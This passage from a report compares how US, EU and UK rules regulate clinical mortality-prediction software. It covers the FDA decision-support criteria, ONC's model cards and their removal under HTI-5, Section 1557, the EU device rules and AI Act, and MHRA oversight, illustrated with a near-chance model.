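3. It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

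Mortality models differ on the first criterion. One blood pressure reading is medical information, but a series of readings can be a pattern, and the FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. The FDA treats software as a device if the software analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn staff that a patient is getting worse. A score based on one set of admission measurements could meet the criterion, but the neural networks that Pias and colleagues tested on 48 hours of intensive-care records probably would not.

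None of the four criteria concerns accuracy, so a model with an AUROC of 0.55 can qualify for the exemption. A model that analyses X-rays cannot, even if its AUROC is 0.95.

### Two predictions of death

The FDA interprets the third criterion as covering software that offers options, such as a list of possible treatments, but not software that gives one specific output. However, in its January 2026 guidance, the agency said it does not intend to enforce device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Two of the examples it gives under this policy are tools that predict death.

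| | Lung-transplant tool | Hospital tool |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts | Death and complications 90 days and one year after a transplant | Death during an operation or hospital stay |
| Uses | The patient's clinical characteristics and published evidence | Near real-time measurements of the body |
| Purpose | Planning before the transplant, with the patient | Immediate escalation of care |
| FDA's position | Does not intend to enforce device rules | Regulated device |

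The agency would no longer leave the lung-transplant tool alone if its developer added medical images, genetic data or other inputs not well accepted for that use. Similarly, it leaves alone a tool that predicts future heart problems from ordinary measurements but regulates one that predicts them within 24 hours.

The FDA draws the line mainly by urgency because it is concerned about automation bias. A clinician in a hurry has no time to check a recommendation, so the agency does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion. In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the law firm Cooley objects that the FDA still supports this concern with only one article, published in 2004 by an aerospace institute. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the concern now has better support, including the experiments in which Jabbour and colleagues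 showed clinicians a biased model.

Those experiments also raise a problem for the exemption, because the clinicians were reading written cases with no emergency, and having time to review a prediction did not protect them. A forecast made months ahead can also matter as much as an alarm, since it could lead a transplant team to turn a patient down. The FDA's distinction therefore puts the most scrutiny on alerts that call staff to the bedside, and less on slow decisions to withhold treatment, where errors are harder to notice.

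Lawyers largely agree about how much the guidance changed. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental shift. National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will decide whether a recommendation is the only appropriate one. This is a problem for mortality models because a 30% risk of death is not a treatment option, so developers have only the guidance's examples to go by.

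### What the FDA wants clinicians to see

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe the tool in plain language, in the software or its labelling. The description should cover:

- the intended users and patients
- the inputs, how staff should obtain them and how good the data must be
- the general method, such as statistical modelling or machine learning
- the patients in the development data, so that clinicians can judge whether they resemble their own
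- the results of studies that validated the tool, including groups in which it did badly or nobody tested it.

The software should also tell the clinician when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. These are recommendations, and a developer may use another approach that lets clinicians review the basis for the output.

The FDA guidance sets no numerical minimum for any of this. One of its examples is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA treats it as a device because the developer does not explain the software's inputs, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables drove each recommendation. The agency does not object to the software's accuracy, and the software could meet the fourth criterion with the same performance if the developer supplied this information.

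The developer of a near-chance mortality model could therefore meet the criterion by honestly reporting an AUROC of 0.55. A clinician would have to know that 0.55 is barely better than chance. Developers decide for themselves whether their software qualifies, and the FDA does not check the description before the software goes on sale.

### Software that needs FDA authorisation

Software that raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis remains a medical device. The FDA puts sepsis-prediction software in class II, the middle of its three risk classes. The product classification covers software intended as an aid, not as the sole basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis or for monitoring treatment.

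A manufacturer of a class II device usually has to show the FDA that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. When no similar device exists, the manufacturer can use the De Novo route. The FDA then attaches **special controls**, requirements that apply to every later device of the same type. Dark Daily reports that Prenosis, a Chicago company, took this route with the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which helps doctors diagnose or predict sepsis within 24 hours of a patient's arrival.

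The FDA's special controls specify the kinds of evidence manufacturers must provide, but reviewers decide what performance is sufficient. *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Predictive Cardiovascular Indicator* (2022) set such controls for software that predicts cardiovascular events. Manufacturers must validate the algorithm on data separate from the training data and support its intended use with clinical data. A sepsis product also needs clinical performance data to support its claims.

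These requirements can still exclude a weak tool. A manufacturer whose alarm had an AUROC of 0.55 would struggle to show that it was as effective as one that had already passed review. The comparison sets a minimum standard in practice, without regulators having to specify a number, and that standard changes with the products on the market.

Few sepsis tools have completed this process. *FDA Product Code SAK*, a listing of FDA records, shows two entries since 2024, from Prenosis and Bayesian Health. The FDA has cleared broader deterioration scores, including CLEWICU for intensive care in 2021 and eCART for ordinary wards in 2024.

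Hospitals have also used alerts without FDA clearance. MedTech Dive reported in 2022 that Epic's widely used sepsis tool had none. Some developers had thought the rules covered diagnosing sepsis but not predicting it, but the FDA made clear that a risk score was still a device. The Epic Deterioration Index also resembles the FDA's example of a regulated alert. The guidance does little to keep weak tools out of hospitals if the FDA doesn't enforce it.

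### Model cards in hospital software

A second federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC, for a time called ASTP), certifies electronic health record software. According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, so any condition of certification affects almost all of them.

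ONC (2024) used this power in its HTI-1 rule. From January 2025, developers who supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software had to show users a set of facts about it, known as a **model card**. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) counts 31 required items, including who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks and training data, how the developer validated it and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks and keep the information up to date.

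The rule covered ordinary mortality scores as well as machine learning. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024) lists APACHE IV, a successor to the APACHE II score, among the covered models. Like the FDA, ONC set no minimum performance, so a developer could comply by publishing a card with an AUROC of 0.55. But the hospital that bought the tool could at least see that figure.

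#### The decision to remove them

In December 2025 ONC proposed to drop the model cards in a deregulatory rule called HTI-5. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* listed 34 of the 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision, including the one that contained the cards. The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the change in a letter from the state's attorney general, which sets out ONC's four reasons:

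- clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards
- the expected savings and benefits had not appeared
- other technology companies in healthcare did not have to provide them
- removing the burden would encourage innovation.

ONC added that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened or edited an item on a card. This is its strongest argument, because a disclosure that nobody reads can't improve care. But the requirement had been in force for only about a year when ONC made the proposal, and hospitals have little reason to publish how often staff open the cards.

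The attorney general's office replied with findings from an inquiry into hospital algorithms that began in 2022. Many hospitals relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were fair and knew little about how the tools worked, because vendors treated the details as proprietary. Providers also told the office that they wanted this information. The letter cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. Members of such a coalition are more likely than other hospitals to care about transparency, and hospitals that want the information may not use it. The letter argues more convincingly that ONC could have rewritten cards that were hard to use.

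Much of the disagreement is about who the cards were for. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing them, and that some said the real readers were the committees that buy and monitor software. That seems right for mortality models, because a nurse on a night shift can't use a validation AUROC, but a committee choosing between two products can reject the one that scored 0.55.

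#### Where the rule stands

ONC released the final HTI-5 rule on 26 October 2026 and published it two days later. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by the congressional auditor GAO, gives the main effective date as 28 December 2026. The model-card requirement was therefore still in force in early December, about three weeks before it was due to end.

ONC removed 14 criteria instead of the 34 it had originally planned to remove, but it still removed the cards. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the certification programme no longer requires developers to display the information, maintain it or manage a predictive tool's risks. The health department estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software companies, welcomed several of the changes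 while it was still studying the rule.

In its final rule, ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal anti-discrimination rules. This division of labour is reasonable for alarms. For tools that the FDA does not regulate, the only similar safeguard is the fourth criterion of the FDA's exemption, under which developers are supposed to show clinicians their validation results. No agency checks those results in advance. Hospitals can still demand a model card in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but those with small budgets and few technical staff are the least likely to know what to ask for.

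### The anti-discrimination duty

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital. A 2024 rule under that section covers "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they involve software. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

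Almost every mortality model falls under this duty because it uses age. The duty is still in force. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule on gender identity, but the ruling did not affect decision tools. According to Nonalgorithmic, once HTI-5 takes effect, the anti-discrimination rule will be the only federal minimum standard for predictive tools outside FDA review.

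The rule sets a minimum standard for fairness but not for accuracy, so a model that ranks everyone equally badly could pass. Checking for sensitive inputs can also miss unfair tools that don't use them. The California letter describes a widely used algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, which led the algorithm to underestimate how ill they were. SOFA has a similar weakness, because it includes creatinine but not race. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such tools, but a hospital that checked only their inputs would miss the problem.

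Model cards helped hospitals with this duty by describing a tool's inputs and training data. Without them, a hospital that bought its model has to ask the vendor for that information.

### The European Union

The EU Medical Device Regulation covers software intended for the prediction or prognosis of disease, including most mortality models sold for clinical use. Unlike the FDA, EU regulators do not exempt a tool because a doctor has time to review its output.

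Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class of decision software by the harm that could follow from the decisions it informs.

| Possible result of the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible decline in health | III |
| Serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Other decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |

A score that helps doctors decide whether to withdraw life support would plausibly be in class III, the highest. A score that only prompts a conversation about a patient's wishes might be in class IIa. The class depends on the purpose the manufacturer states, so the manufacturer has some influence over it. Any score used for diagnosis or treatment decisions needs approval from a **notified body**, an independent organisation that checks devices before they go on sale.

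Under the EU Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer has to show that the device performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. For a class III device, it normally also has to run a clinical investigation. The regulation sets no minimum AUROC, but a reviewer can conclude that a device with an AUROC of 0.55 brings no benefit. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, including changes that would put much software in lower risk classes.

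Hospitals that build their own devices can avoid this review. Article 5(5) of the regulation lets a health institution make and use a device on its own patients if it documents the design, meets the general safety and performance requirements, and justifies why no equivalent product on the market would meet those patients' needs. National authorities can inspect the documentation, but the device doesn't need approval before it is used.

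#### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need review by a notified body. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy for the system's purpose but sets no number. Developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks, which might eventually make "appropriate" more specific.

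The EU AI Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. The FDA instead considers automation bias when deciding which software to regulate.

These duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The listed uses include triage of emergency patients, so a mortality score that ranks people in an emergency department could come under the earlier date. Systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. A model that barely beats chance and is sold in 2027 could stay in use for years without meeting the Act's accuracy article, though the device regulation would still apply to it.

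### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain under regulations from 2002, which follow an older EU directive. Northern Ireland uses the current EU device rules. In its guidance, the MHRA usually treats decision-support software as a device if it applies automated reasoning, even a simple calculation. A mortality score that informs treatment would normally count as a device.

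The older rules are less strict about software than Rule 11. They put much of it in class I, the lowest, where the manufacturer declares that its own product complies and no outside body reviews the evidence. Software that monitors vital signs can fall in a higher class and need independent approval. The MHRA has said it intends to move many software products into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend a new framework. It also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which companies test AI devices with regulators before wider use.

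The National Health Service has separate clinical safety standards for software. The supplier and the hospital must each appoint a qualified clinician to oversee safety and keep a log of hazards. A hospital that followed the standards carefully should record "the score misses most deaths" as a hazard, but the standards set no limit on how many deaths a score can miss.

NICE's advice against suicide risk tools is the closest any British body has come to rejecting a class of predictions as too weak. It is a clinical guideline, so it covers how staff treat patients but does not stop companies from selling the software.

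### One weak tool under each set of rules

Suppose a hospital has a mortality model with an AUROC of 0.55. One version calculates a patient's one-year risk once, at admission, from ordinary record data, and doctors see it when they plan the patient's care. The other recalculates the risk every hour from vital signs and calls a response team when it is high. The hospital could buy or build either version.

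| Rules | Planning score from a vendor | Hourly alarm from a vendor | Either one, built by the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Probably no review, if clinicians can see the validation results | Probably stopped at clearance | Unclear, and a review before use is unlikely |
| US model cards, until 28 December 2026 | AUROC disclosed, if supplied with certified software | AUROC disclosed, if supplied with certified software | Hospital decides what to record |
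| US model cards, after that date | Disclosed only if the contract requires it | Disclosed only if the contract requires it | No duty |
| Section 1557 | Hospital checks for discrimination | Hospital checks for discrimination | Hospital checks for discrimination |
| EU device rules | Probably stopped by a notified body | Probably stopped by a notified body | Hospital documents its own case |
| EU AI Act, once its duties apply | Accuracy stated in the instructions | Accuracy stated in the instructions | Probably outside the high-risk duties |
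| Great Britain | Manufacturer may be able to approve its own product | Probably needs outside approval | Mostly the hospital's own safety checks |

Several of these cells are marked "probably" because the answer depends on how the manufacturer describes the tool's purpose and how strictly a reviewer reads the evidence. Reviewers assess a device against its stated purpose, so a company that claimed only that its score "supports awareness of prognosis" would need less evidence than one that claimed its score finds patients who will die.

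The alarm would have the most trouble with regulators, because a reviewer at the FDA or a notified body would see how few of its flags were correct before any hospital did. The planning score would get a similar review in the EU but probably not in the US, even though doctors might use it to decide that intensive treatment was no longer worthwhile.

Hospital-built versions would mostly escape outside review. The FDA's registration rules exempt practitioners who make devices only for their own practice, though how far a large hospital system can rely on that exemption is unsettled. In Europe, the hospital would have to write a justification, which might lead someone to notice how low the AUROC is. In the US, noticing the problem could depend entirely on whether the hospital tests its own models, and many hospitals don't.

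False claims about a tool's performance would bring in other authorities. According to the California letter, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with a healthcare AI company accused of making false claims about its products. A vendor that advertised an AUC of 0.85 and delivered 0.55 could face a similar case. Consumer law would give regulators little reason to act against a vendor that disclosed the 0.55.

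Device regulation would also not have covered two of the weakest predictors that American institutions have put into official rules. The hospice guideline for dementia was a payment criterion on paper, not a product, and states wrote SOFA into their ventilator plans as public policy. Section 1557 does cover paper tools, so a hospital using SOFA today would have to consider whether it discriminates, but no device rule would require anyone to check whether SOFA predicts which patients will die.
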